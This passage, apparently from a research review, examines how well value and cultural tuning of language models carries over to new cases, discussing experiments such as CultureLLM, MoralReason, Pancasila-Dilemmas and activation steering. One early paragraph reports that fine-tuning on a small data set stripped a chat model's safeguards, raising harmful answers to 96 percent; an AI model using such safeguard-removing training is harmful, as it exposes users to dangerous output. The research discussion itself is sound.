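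Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. In base Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, they froze every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal signals into token probabilities. They then trained this layer to imitate Llama 2-Chat, Meta's instruction-trained version. The earlier layers processed the prompt exactly as before, so any improvement had to come from choosing different words.

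The new last layer reproduced the whole improvement in safety. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave harmful answers to 66 percent of dangerous requests, while both Llama 2-Chat and the model with the new layer gave none. Averaged over the two model sizes, the new layer achieved 78 percent of Llama 2-Chat's gain on a test of truthfulness and 58 percent of its gain in school mathematics. Alignment was thus only partly superficial in these models.

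One of the mathematics problems, which asks for the total cost of an order of pastries, illustrates the difference. The model with the new layer set the problem out step by step, as Llama 2-Chat did, and found the right cost for each item. It then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694. A locally tuned model might make the same kind of error with values, first writing respectfully about the father's concern and then deciding as the base model would.

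The experiment did not include conflicts between cultural values. A model can refuse dangerous requests with the same few opening words each time, but to weigh family duty against confidentiality, it must work out how each option would affect the people involved. Value conflicts are therefore presumably more like the mathematics test than the safety test. Chen and colleagues also trained the layer on questions from the same collections they used for testing, so even the complete recovery of safety is weak evidence about unfamiliar items.

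Shallow changes may also be easy to undo. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on a small data set known to weaken its safeguards, its rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 96 percent. Adding back a separately stored copy of the superficial changes reduced the rate to 8 percent. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes a related effect, *rebound*, in which tuned models quickly move back towards their pretraining distribution when someone trains them in the opposite direction. Rebound requires further training, unlike fallback, which can occur when an unchanged tuned model meets an unfamiliar case. It could still affect a national developer who adds local values and then trains the model on foreign office tasks.

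### What a derivative inherits

Câmara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that most national models descend from a few foreign model families and that fine-tuning leaves their decisive properties unchanged. He includes vocabulary, knowledge, cultural alignment, memorised data and the licence among these properties, but he measured only the vocabulary, the set of tokens into which a model divides text.

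He counted the tokens that seven tokenizers, the programs that make this division, need for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. For each language he calculated

premium = tokens needed in that language / tokens needed in English.

The premium for Amharic fell from 10.0 under a 2023 commercial tokenizer to 6.8 under its 2024 successor, and the premium for Hindi fell from 5.4 to 1.5. If a service charges by the token, an Amharic user would still pay almost seven times as much for the same text. A tokenizer built for Portuguese had a lower premium than all six global tokenizers for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South. Câmara acknowledges that shared spelling conventions may explain part of that advantage.

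The measurements are useful evidence about these costs, which a derivative inherits almost automatically because its developer has to retrain the input layer to replace the vocabulary. Any further training, however, can change a model's cultural defaults. Câmara argues that these defaults persist, citing earlier research that includes findings that models' opinions reflect the populations that dominate their pretraining data. He doesn't compare any derivative's values with those of its base model, so this claim remains a hypothesis. He also proposes eight tests for buyers of supposedly sovereign models, covering matters such as data handling, memorisation and consistency, but none of them measures cultural values. He declares a conflict of interest because he founded a company that develops language models.

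### Evidence that would count against fallback

Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can change a model's stances quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining fixes them. They trained base Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two data sets built mainly to teach models to follow instructions. They then tested the models on 550 questions about eleven topics, with GPT-4o classifying each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training the smaller Llama on WildChat, a set of conversations between real users and an OpenAI model, raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the run. Training it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, instead raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

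These results rule out only the simplest version of the fallback account. WildChat and Alpaca both contained some material close to the test questions. The trait that spread may have been a general habit of neutrality or agreement, since most of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and most of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Raw models may also have weaker defaults than the instruction-trained models that some national developers start from.

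Almost any training can disturb a model's answers, so a departure from the defaults is not enough to show carry-over. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) trained a small multilingual model on as few as 2,000 sentences from the Bible, the Quran, Wikipedia or news articles. Between 7 and 43 percent of its answers to questions based on the WVS changed, depending on the text and language. For a given test language, mostly the same answers tended to change regardless of the training text's language. Choenni and colleagues suggest that the text's meaning may not have been the main cause.

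A developer can check for this by training two copies of the base model on the same survey questions, one with the local ranking of family duty and freedom and the other with the reverse. If both copies shift towards family duty in the office cases, the format or the extra training is responsible. If they shift in opposite directions by about as much as they do on familiar questions, the ranking has carried over, and the fallback account is wrong for those cases.

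Training two different base models on the same local data would be a harder test. Suppose that one sides with the family in 20 percent of office cases and the other in 50 percent, while a local panel does so in 60 percent. Complete fallback would leave the models at 20 and 50 percent. If each model started with the same probability in every case, and both learned a margin of 2 throughout, they would reach about 65 and 88 percent. Their odds would still differ by a factor of four, because the formula multiplies both models' default odds by the same amount. Christian and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their reward models, although it narrowed with more data. If both models instead ended up near the panel's 60 percent on cases unlike anything in the training data, a common margin added to different defaults could not explain the result, and the local data would have largely replaced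 the defaults.

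## Which training data and methods carry further?

Developers can't dictate how a model extends a learned preference to new cases, but they can choose its training data. Researchers have trained models on survey answers, descriptions of local customs, role-played conversations, pairs of contrasting choices and step-by-step moral reasoning. Some of these experiments changed the model's output outside the training format more than others. All of them study value tuning in general. One starts from several models, including released Southeast Asian ones, but none compares a released national model with its base model.

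### Survey answers

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) made an early and widely copied attempt in *CultureLLM*. They chose 50 WVS questions on seven topics, including migration, security and religion. Because 50 examples are too few for training, they had GPT-4 rephrase each question and swap in synonyms, and they kept the culture's original answer. A filter removed rewordings that strayed too far from the original meaning, but it wasn't very strict, and one published example changes the goal of making one's parents proud to the hope of bringing "vanity" to them.

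The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, for about six dollars each. They defined cultures by language, so the "Arabic" answers were averages for Jordan and Iraq. They then tested the models on a very different task, labeling texts in the nine languages as offensive, hateful, biased, spam and so on. The tuned models scored 8.1 percent higher on average than untuned GPT-3.5.

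Li and colleagues expected survey answers to help with such tasks because a psychological theory holds that people's attitudes are consistent with their behaviour. But a country's opinion on whether men make better political leaders has no obvious connection to whether a message is spam. Training on hundreds of short questions with fixed answers might make a model better at any labelling task, whatever the answers are.

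Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, found evidence for this second explanation. They used the same kind of survey data and a test collection of 68,607 texts, and added Greek as a tenth culture. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each culture on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The prompt named the country both before and after tuning.

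They scored the labels with F1, which is higher when a model finds more of the offensive texts and raises fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 100. Survey training alone did not raise the average score of any instruction-trained model. Gemma went from 40.4 to 39.2, Qwen from 49.1 to about 48, and Llama from 30.0 to either 28.0 or 29.6 (the published tables differ slightly). Only the raw pretrained version of Llama improved, from 23.8 to 27.2.

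The models did, however, get better at answering in the required form. The share of invalid answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the options, fell from 20.1 to 14.7 percent in raw Llama and from 21.2 to 10.8 percent in the instruction-trained version. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the survey data improved instruction-following without necessarily improving the models' grasp of cultural values. They also trained a single Llama adapter on the survey answers of all ten cultures. It averaged 34.6, well above the separate national adapters, so the amount of training data may have mattered more than whose answers it contained.

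Survey training looks much more successful when the questions stay the same. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the WVS answers of 2,012 people in Singapore to 214 questions. They trained seven models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters to give the most common answer in each of 50 subgroups, such as Buddhists or Malay women. They then tested the models on 48 new combinations, such as Chinese Buddhists or Indians aged 35 to 44.

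Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on average. Sailor2, a model built for Southeast Asia, gained the most, rising from 35.6 to 72.0 percent. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini gained only 2.9 points. GPT-4.1 scored 57.4 percent without this training. Before tuning, the regional model SEA-LION was the most accurate of the seven, but only slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 8B (53.0 against 51.4 percent).

The subgroups were new in this test, but all 214 questions had appeared in the training data, which makes them even more familiar than held-out survey questions. On 49 of the questions, all the subgroups gave the same most common answer, and on many others they differed little. A model could therefore improve a lot by memorising Singapore's usual answer to each question, without learning how ethnicity and religion combine.

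Tan and colleagues also asked the models to discuss the same questions in their own words, which tests whether the effect of tuning carries over to a new format. A separate language model compared each reply with one from GPT-4.1 and decided which better fitted the subgroup's actual answer. Tuning raised the models' win rate by 2.2 points on average, and several of the individual changes could not be distinguished from chance. This gain was far smaller than the gain in accuracy when the models answered with a number, though win rate and accuracy are not on the same scale.

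The gains were also uneven. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups narrowed, but the relative gap in the size of errors widened. Before tuning, the models already imitated young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans better than they imitated other groups. Because a father and daughter belong to different generations, a model tuned this way may represent one more accurately than the other.

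### Customs, stories and conversations

Survey answers don't describe what people do, so Adilazuarda and colleagues added two sources that do: Wikipedia articles about each culture, and NormAd, the collection of etiquette stories that Agarwal and colleagues used to test Indian models. Each NormAd training entry combined background on a country, a rule, a short story and an explanation of whether the behaviour in the story follows the rule.

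To measure whether the adapters remained distinct, the researchers tested every adapter on every culture's texts. If M(i, j) is the F1 score of the adapter for culture i on the texts of culture j, and there are n cultures, then

C-DIST = (1/n) × Σ M(i, i) / max over j of M(j, i).

This *cultural distinctiveness* score divides the result of each culture's own adapter by the best result any adapter achieved on the same texts, then averages these ratios across cultures. It equals 1 if every culture's own adapter does best. With survey data alone, Llama scored 0.76. Of the ten adapters, the Spanish one did best on eight of the ten test sets, including the Arabic set, where the Arabic adapter's score was 42 percent of the Spanish adapter's.

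The table gives the C-DIST score for each kind of training data, followed by the average F1 score. All three models are instruction-trained.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | F1 30.0 | F1 40.4 | F1 49.1 |
| WVS | 0.76, F1 29.6 | 0.81, F1 39.2 | 0.92, F1 48.1 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78, F1 31.2 | 0.80, F1 37.3 | 0.90, F1 46.0 |
| WVS and NormAd | 0.89, F1 40.9 | 0.83, F1 40.0 | 0.94, F1 47.7 |
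| All three | 0.76, F1 38.2 | 0.73, F1 37.9 | 0.86, F1 44.1 |

Adding NormAd raised Llama's distinctiveness from 0.76 to 0.89 and its F1 score by 11 points. Its share of invalid answers fell only slightly further, from 10.8 to 8.9 percent, so better formatting probably explains little of this gain. In Gemma and Qwen, distinctiveness rose by just 0.02, and neither model labelled the texts better than it had without any tuning. Wikipedia helped Llama slightly and made the other two slightly worse.

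Another weakness of the distinctiveness score is that ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1, because each would equal the best result on every test set. Qwen's high scores may therefore mean only that tuning hardly changed how it labelled texts, which would also fit its nearly constant F1 score. The score is more informative for Llama, whose adapters clearly differed from one another. Even so, Llama's 0.89 means another culture's adapter often did better than the local one.

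The most plausible reason for NormAd's advantage in Llama is that its stories resemble the test. Judging whether a guest was rude and judging whether a comment is offensive both require applying a social rule to a particular case. An office decision about a private message requires this too, but in that case two rules conflict, and neither the stories nor the offensiveness labels were designed to contain such conflicts.

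Training on stories can also cause problems. After the researchers trained Llama on NormAd alone, it gave invalid answers to 72 percent of the multiple-choice questions in a general knowledge test. It gave no invalid answers before this training, or when the training data also included the survey questions. Developers who use stories should therefore mix them with examples in other formats.

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, tested carry-over in the opposite direction, from social behaviour to survey answers. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play both people in conversations set in China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Mexico or Japan, such as a meeting in a Suzhou teahouse. Each character had a private goal, such as making sure a research project served the university's interests. The researchers trained smaller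 models on these conversations and on notes explaining what each speaker intended and how this related to local expectations.

The researchers then asked the smaller models 44 World Values Survey questions about social values, with descriptions of real respondents in the prompt. They compared the models' answers with people's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence fell from 0.601 to 0.511 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5 7B did not improve when the questions were in English (0.482 before and 0.488 after), and Mistral 7B hardly changed.

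As something close to a matched control, Liu and colleagues also trained Llama on mathematics conversations in the same format, which reduced the mismatch to 0.582. About a fifth of the improvement could therefore have come from further training on conversations of any kind. The content of the cultural data accounts for most of the rest. The cultural conversations alone reduced the mismatch to 0.570 and the notes alone had no effect, but the two together produced the full improvement.

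The conversations may have contained some of the survey's results in another form. The role-play prompts used each country's position on Hofstede's dimensions and on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which researchers calculate from WVS answers. The 70-billion-parameter model could have turned those positions into dialogue, from which the smaller model then learned them. That would still be carry-over from one format to another, but it wouldn't show that ordinary local conversations have the same effect.

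### Choices in invented dilemmas

Another approach is to train a model on decisions and then check its opinions. Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, did this for sixteen countries. They used the Global Preferences Survey, which scores each country on six traits: trust, risk taking, patience, altruism, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment). They kept only the sign of each score, which shows whether the country is above or below the world average.

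The researchers had language models write 658 dilemmas, each with two replies, one meant to show more of a trait than the other. In one dilemma, a student who once tutored the narrator for free now needs someone to review a project. The narrator either sets aside the evening for it or offers a quick scan the next morning. Argentina is slightly above average on positive reciprocity, so the researchers labeled the first reply as better in its training data. For a country below average, they reversed the labels. They then used DPO to train a Llama 3.1 8B adapter for each country on 526 pairs.

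On pairs outside the training data, the adapters preferred the intended reply 82 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the adapters World Values Survey questions in a prompt that named no country. On nine questions about trust in groups and institutions such as family, strangers and parliament, the adapters' ranking of the countries correlated at 0.74 with the trust scores behind the training labels. Each of the seven adapters for countries with above-average trust scored higher than any of the nine for the other countries. When the researchers told a model without an adapter to answer as a typical adult from each country, the correlation was −0.07, although technical differences between the runs make this comparison rough.

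The trained signal therefore carried over from invented dilemmas to survey questions even though the prompt gave no reminder of the country. Few of the other experiments test that. Results for the other traits were mixed, with correlations of 0.59 for positive reciprocity (on a single question), 0.52 for risk taking, 0.29 for altruism and 0.01 for negative reciprocity. The two questions about patience had correlations of 0.01 and 0.44. The WVS has no close counterpart for several of these traits, so a low correlation may reflect poorly matched questions rather than fallback.

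Whether the adapters resemble real people is still unresolved. The correlation between their trust answers and those of WVS respondents was 0.32, with a 95 percent range from −0.22 to 0.77. Part of the difficulty is that, across the same sixteen countries, respondents' WVS trust answers had a correlation of only 0.39 with their countries' scores in the Global Preferences Survey. A model could therefore keep the trained priority perfectly and still rank countries differently from WVS respondents.

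With the same neutral prompt, the tuned models' distributions of answers were also slightly further from people's than the untuned model's were (a distance of 0.487 against 0.462, where 0 is a perfect match). When the prompt named the country, the untuned model's distance fell to 0.369. The runs are again not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the adapters made the answers more realistic.

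The United States is above average on all six traits and Mexico is below average on all six. The American training data therefore always label the "more" reply as better, and the Mexican data use the same pairs with every label reversed. Any feature that distinguishes the "more" replies from the others, such as warmth or eagerness to help, would explain the labels as well as six separate preferences would. Mexico and Russia have identical labels, as do India and Greece, and Indonesia and Egypt, so the sixteen countries provide only thirteen different sets of training labels.

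This problem affects the trust result too. The countries with above-average trust are above average on three to six of the traits, while the other countries are above average on none to three. An adapter that had learned only to favour the "more" replies in general, in proportion to how often its labels did, would separate the two groups almost as well as one that had learned about trust. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that joint training prevents them from tracing an answer to a single trait. Retraining the adapters with only the trust labels reversed would help show whether they had learned about trust, but the researchers have not yet run a test of that kind.

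### Training a model to reason from a principle

None of the methods described so far trains the model to work out an answer from a principle. An and Du (2026) tried this in *MoralReason* with three ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism favours the action that produces the most good, deontology the action that respects one's duties, and virtue ethics the action that a person of good character would take.

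They started with 680 dilemmas from MoralChoice, an existing collection. Human annotators had disagreed about which of the two actions in each dilemma was better. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each dilemma under each framework, and treated the action it chose as the correct answer for that framework. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the answer under the other two frameworks was to refuse.

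An and Du trained a small raw model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, first to write out its reasoning and then to follow one framework. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning, for the second stage. The model writes several answers to the same dilemma, a program scores each one, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. An answer earned 3 points if its choice matched the framework, lost 1 if it did not, and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It could earn up to another 2 for using words associated with the framework.

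The researchers kept only the 171 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed, trained on the first 119 and tested on the last 50. The test prompt named no framework and simply asked the model to choose the most appropriate action. They calculated an alignment score in two steps. The raw score s for a framework is the average probability that the model gives to the actions that fit it. The final score compares the three frameworks:

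alignment score for f = exp(s_f/τ) / Σ exp(s_g/τ),

where the sum covers all three frameworks g and τ controls how strongly the formula magnifies differences. The three scores always add up to 1.

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 each for utilitarianism and deontology. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score to 0.964, and deontological training raised the deontological score to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics lowered the virtue ethics score. An and Du suggest that the model already favoured virtue ethics so strongly that further training was ineffective.

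These gains don't measure the percentage of decisions that changed. Since raw scores can differ by at most 1, the utilitarian model's final scores (0.964, 0.014 and 0.022) imply that τ is no higher than about 0.24. At that value, the original lead of virtue ethics, 0.586 against 0.207, would correspond to a difference of about 25 percentage points in the raw scores, and a lower τ would make the difference smaller. The figures also come from the best point in each training run, which the researchers picked using the test results. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined, so this choice probably inflated that result in particular.

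An and Du's training and test dilemmas differ very little. Both sets come from the same collection, have the same two-option format, and take their correct answers from the same model. An and Du describe the test dilemmas as outside the training distribution, but by the definition used here they are familiar items, and the results show generalization to new stories, not to a new kind of task. The test dilemmas are still more demanding than a reworded survey question, because the model has to work out which option the framework favours in each new story.

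A simpler habit might also have produced some of the right answers. In the labels that An and Du report, the first option fits deontology in 74.7 percent of dilemmas and utilitarianism in 58.5 percent. All of that difference must come from the dilemmas on which the frameworks disagree, about a quarter of the collection. If these labels are typical of the whole collection, the second option is the utilitarian choice in roughly two-thirds or more of those dilemmas. A model could then score well by preferring the second option, or by preferring to act when the alternative is to refuse. Presenting each dilemma with its options in both orders would test whether the model prefers the second option.

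It is also unclear how much the written reasoning contributed. An and Du rewarded both the right choice and the right vocabulary, and they don't report a comparison model trained on choices alone. The model may have learned to add utilitarian phrases to decisions it reached some other way.

### Why a rule may carry further than a national profile

Despite these weaknesses, there are good reasons to expect an explicit ethical rule to carry over more easily than a country's survey profile. The instruction to produce the most good applies to any dilemma in which the model can estimate the consequences. A profile covers only the issues in the survey, and Khan and colleagues found that a country's position on one or two cultural dimensions does little to predict its position on the others. The model would have to work out for itself most of the argument from "family duty is important" to a decision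 about the father's e-mail.

A base model's training data also probably includes many texts that apply utilitarian or deontological reasoning to particular cases, so tuning may only need to make one of these ways of reasoning more likely. Far fewer texts probably work through an office dilemma the way most people in Vietnam, for example, would see it. If the model never learned this way of judging, a small amount of tuning has little to reinforce.

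Consistent training answers also help. In MoralReason, one model applied one rule to every case, so the training answers followed a pattern that another model could learn. People in one country disagree, and the same person may put family first when asked about care but privacy first when asked about letters. A training set that accurately reflects these judgments will contain answers that no short rule can reproduce.

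But a rule that simple would be a poor substitute for a profile. As the utilitarian model improved, its scores for the other two frameworks fell almost to zero. People who rank family duty above personal freedom usually care about both, but a model that learned family duty as an overriding rule would forward the daughter's message every time. It might show strong carry-over on the office cases and still match local judgment less closely than the base model did.

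Nobody has compared a rule and a profile under equal conditions. MoralReason used a different model, training method and test from the survey experiments, and its test items were much closer to its training data than offensive comments are to WVS questions. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same base model with the same method and number of examples. One copy would learn from local people's survey answers, and the other from cases that local people had decided, with their reasons, including cases in which they put family duty second. Testing both on the office cases, which resemble neither training set, would then show which copy had moved closer to the local panel.

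## What do models choose in moral dilemmas written for a particular country?

The training experiments described so far tested models on survey questions, text labels, games and quarrels from Reddit. A developer in Jakarta would rather know what a model chooses in conflicts that Indonesians face. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 50 models, including released Indonesian and Southeast Asian models and the models they were built from.

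### Dilemmas from Indonesian news

Pancasila is the official ideology of the Indonesian state. It has five principles, and the test has a different number of dilemmas for each:

- religion, or belief in one God (92 dilemmas)
- humanity that is just and civilised (430)
- the unity of Indonesia (290)
- democracy guided by wisdom (552)
- social justice for all (470)

The researchers collected 279,362 headlines that the news site Kompas published in 2024 and removed similar ones, leaving 9,155. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out 2,075 that suggested a conflict over one of the principles. It then turned each article into a short scenario without names, a question that puts the reader in the story, and four possible actions. The researchers told it to avoid options that were clearly right or wrong.

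An invented item in this format might make the reader a district head dealing with street vendors who have taken over the pavement outside a hospital, so that ambulances struggle to get through. The options are to clear the vendors today, let them stay because their families need the income, leave the matter to the next administration, or work with the vendors and the hospital to find a new site. Psychologists call these four styles of handling conflict competing, accommodating, avoiding and collaborating, and a fifth style is compromising. According to labels from a smaller OpenAI model, the four options represent four different styles in 92.3 percent of the real items.

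Two native speakers, both doctoral students, checked each dilemma for clear language, neutrality and plausible options. They accepted 1,713, asked for changes to 121 and rejected 241, which left 1,834. The researchers recruited 185 Indonesians from eight regions and 17 ethnic groups, and five of them answered each dilemma. People could choose only among actions that GPT-4o had generated, so the test may leave out the response many Indonesians would have preferred.

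The five respondents often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.17 for unity to 0.19 for humanity.

### Regional models and their bases

Supryadi and colleagues score a model's answer in two ways. The Probability Match Score (PMS) is the share of the five respondents who chose the same answer:

PMS = respondents who chose the model's answer / all respondents.

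The Max-Vote Agreement Score (MVAS) is 1 if the model chose the most popular answer, or one tied for most popular, and 0 otherwise. If three people would find the vendors a new site and two would clear them, a model that clears them gets a PMS of 0.4 and an MVAS of 0.

All the prompts were in Indonesian. A plain prompt contained only the dilemma, while a Pancasila prompt also told the model to answer as an Indonesian who lives by the five principles. With the plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest PMS, 0.515, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The Pancasila prompt slightly lowered most models' scores but raised Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.425 to 0.504. That increase may have more to do with format than with values, because the software read only the first eight tokens of each reply. One very small Qwen model scored 0.012 with the plain prompt, well below guessing, so it must rarely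 have given a usable letter.

The models matched people best on democracy, and they did worst and varied most on unity and religion. People agreed with each other least on unity, which limits how well any model can match them. Disagreement doesn't explain the result for religion, where people agreed about as much as on democracy, though 92 dilemmas is a small sample.

Four regional models appear beside the instruction-trained versions of their bases. Sahabat-AI is Indonesian, and the SEA-LION models cover Southeast Asia.

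| Base model → regional model | PMS, plain | MVAS, plain | PMS, Pancasila | MVAS, Pancasila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B → Sahabat-AI v1 | 0.484 → 0.490 | 0.675 → 0.686 | 0.479 → 0.486 | 0.661 → 0.679 |
| Gemma 2 9B → SEA-LION v3 | 0.484 → 0.485 | 0.675 → 0.682 | 0.479 → 0.491 | 0.661 → 0.688 |
| Gemma 3 27B → SEA-LION v4 | 0.497 → 0.497 | 0.694 → 0.693 | 0.490 → 0.492 | 0.686 → 0.688 |
| Qwen3 32B → SEA-LION v4 | 0.506 → 0.508 | 0.708 → 0.711 | 0.500 → 0.501 | 0.702 → 0.703 |

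Supryadi and colleagues conclude that regional data improve alignment with local values. Nearly all the differences are in that direction, but they are tiny. With the plain prompt, Sahabat-AI agreed with the majority on about 20 more of the 1,834 dilemmas than Gemma 2 did. This gain of 0.011 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.015 if the two models' answers are treated as independent. A dilemma-by-dilemma comparison could be more precise, but the researchers do not report one. The largest gain, for SEA-LION v3 with the Pancasila prompt, is about 49 dilemmas.

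Sahabat-AI's developers started from the raw version of Gemma 2, which had a PMS of 0.426 with the plain prompt. Google's instruction training raised this to 0.484, closing about nine-tenths of the gap between the raw model and Sahabat-AI, which scored 0.490. Most of Sahabat-AI's apparent gain over the raw model could therefore have come from ordinary assistant training.

The study has no matched control and does not test whether regional training changed the models' answers to familiar value questions. Sahabat-AI was further pretrained and instruction-tuned in Indonesian and other languages of the country, which is closer to language tuning than to value tuning. The result is therefore not evidence of carry-over or of fallback. It does show that Gemma 2 already agreed with the Indonesian majority on about two-thirds of the dilemmas. The other 600 or so would be the place to look for carry-over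 after deliberate value tuning, if more than five people answered each one.

The researchers also removed the options and let the models write their own answers. Most models proposed a collaborative solution, often in more than 75 percent of cases, whereas people's choices were spread more evenly over the five styles. Sahabat-AI and another regional model, SeaLLMs, avoided or competed more often, so their answers were closer to people's choices. But people chose from four options that usually represented four different styles, which gave them less opportunity to favour one. If they had written their own answers, many might also have proposed talking to everyone involved.

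### Value tuning in Sri Lanka

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) tuned research models, rather than released national ones, on Sri Lankan values and compared each with its base model. They surveyed 205 Sri Lankans online and kept the 40 of 51 candidate values that more than half endorsed. They then used local news to create about 120,000 training examples in English and Sinhala. Each example gives a situation and a value, and the target answer explains how the situation supports the value. They also added 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala to the training data.

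Each of the test's 1,000 items presents two statements, and the model decides whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable. The table shows results for three base models, averaged over both languages. The last column divides accuracy by the share of usable answers.

| Base model and method | Accuracy | Unusable answers | Accuracy among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all weights | 0.610 → 0.863 | 18.2% → 0% | 0.75 → 0.86 |
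| Qwen3.5 4B, LoRA | 0.610 → 0.790 | 18.2% → 0.7% | 0.75 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LoRA | 0.645 → 0.736 | 13.8% → 1.2% | 0.75 → 0.74 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 0.734 → 0.569 | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.73 → 0.57 |

Learning to give a valid answer could account for about half of the improvement in the fully tuned Qwen model and all of the improvement in the 9-billion-parameter model. After tuning, Aya's judgments became much worse, even though it wrote the best English explanations of values in the study. It had learned the task it was trained on but couldn't use the same values in another format. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that Aya may need different training settings.

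The smaller Qwen model's remaining gain is not clearly a gain in Sri Lankan values either. There was no matched control, and the general Sinhala instructions may have helped the model understand the questions. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.953 without tuning, so a strong general model already gives the expected answer on nearly all the items. The training examples also never set one value against another, because every explanation had to support the value it named.

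### Do survey positions predict choices in scenarios?

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* takes its dilemmas from WVS questions instead of national news. In one scenario, based on the question about the importance of religion, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change. A Google model drafted the 600 scenarios in English. The researchers used 300 to develop their method and 300 to test it. Two people and an Anthropic model checked the test set, and all but four scenarios received approval from at least two of the three.

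The researchers also asked 65 Vietnamese people the ten original survey questions, followed by 30 matching scenarios. Participants' survey answers were significantly related to their choices on six of the ten issues. The correlation was 0.65 for the importance of God, 0.58 for respect for authority and 0.57 for attitudes to homosexuality. The researchers also count trust among the six, but its correlation was −0.30, so unless they coded that scale in reverse, more trusting people chose the trusting option less often. They found no significant relation for the other four issues, which were national pride, happiness, signing petitions, and the priority of security over self-expression.

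These results about people are more encouraging than those of Yao and colleagues, whose general values questionnaire barely predicted choices in particular situations. This may be because the question and the scenario here concern the same issue. If so, a developer could use survey answers about authority to guess how people would decide a case about authority.

Small instruction-trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, all leaned further towards secular and self-expression values in the dilemma scenarios than in direct survey questions. So even before any tuning, a model's survey answers don't reliably predict its choices in a dilemma.

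To change these choices, the researchers used *activation steering*, which leaves the model's weights alone. They gave a model the same situation twice, followed once by each option, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer. They averaged the differences over many scenarios to get a direction v, and then added a multiple of it while the model ran:

h′ = h + αv,

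where h is the original activation and α sets the strength. The table shows how far each model was from India and Vietnam on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The profile is a prompt that describes a person with the country's average survey answers.

| Country and model | Default | Country named | Profile | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Gemma | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| India, Llama | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
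| India, Qwen | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Vietnam, Gemma | 3.05 | 2.95 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Vietnam, Llama | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.53 | 1.14 |
| Vietnam, Qwen | 2.97 | 2.78 | 2.87 | 0.30 |

Naming the country had very little effect. Steering combined with the profile had a large effect on Qwen and a much smaller one on Llama. The profile alone brought Gemma closer to Vietnam. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 0.608 to 0.536 in Gemma and from 0.734 to 0.700 in Qwen.

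Steering was also imprecise. When the researchers steered a model without a profile along one axis of the map, it also moved 0.72 to 0.81 times as far along the other. A developer who wanted more traditional answers about family and religion might also get answers that show less trust in strangers. The two axes are also correlated across real countries (0.47), so some of the movement along the second axis may reflect how people's values go together.

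Steering can therefore change the default choices in these dilemmas a lot, at least in some models. But the steering direction came from scenarios of the same kind, and the researchers chose its strength separately for each country to reduce the distance, so the result covers only familiar kinds of dilemma. The target was also people's survey answers rather than their choices in the scenarios, so Qwen's distance of 0.30 from Vietnam does not mean that it would decide about the holidays as most Vietnamese people would.

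### The effect of the prompt language

Regional training often changes how well a model handles a language, which can affect its choices even if its priorities stay the same. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of language without any tuning, giving 13 open-weight models moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. On questions translated from English, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish ones in 18 percent of cases, their Russian ones in 20 percent and their Chinese ones in 21 percent. The model and the question were the same each time, so the difference came from the language, including any errors in translation.

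Using a community's own language didn't reliably bring the models closer to its judgments. On questions from a Chinese benchmark, they did best in Russian. The team also tested them on UniMoral, which has 194 dilemmas in each language, written and judged by speakers of that language. F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

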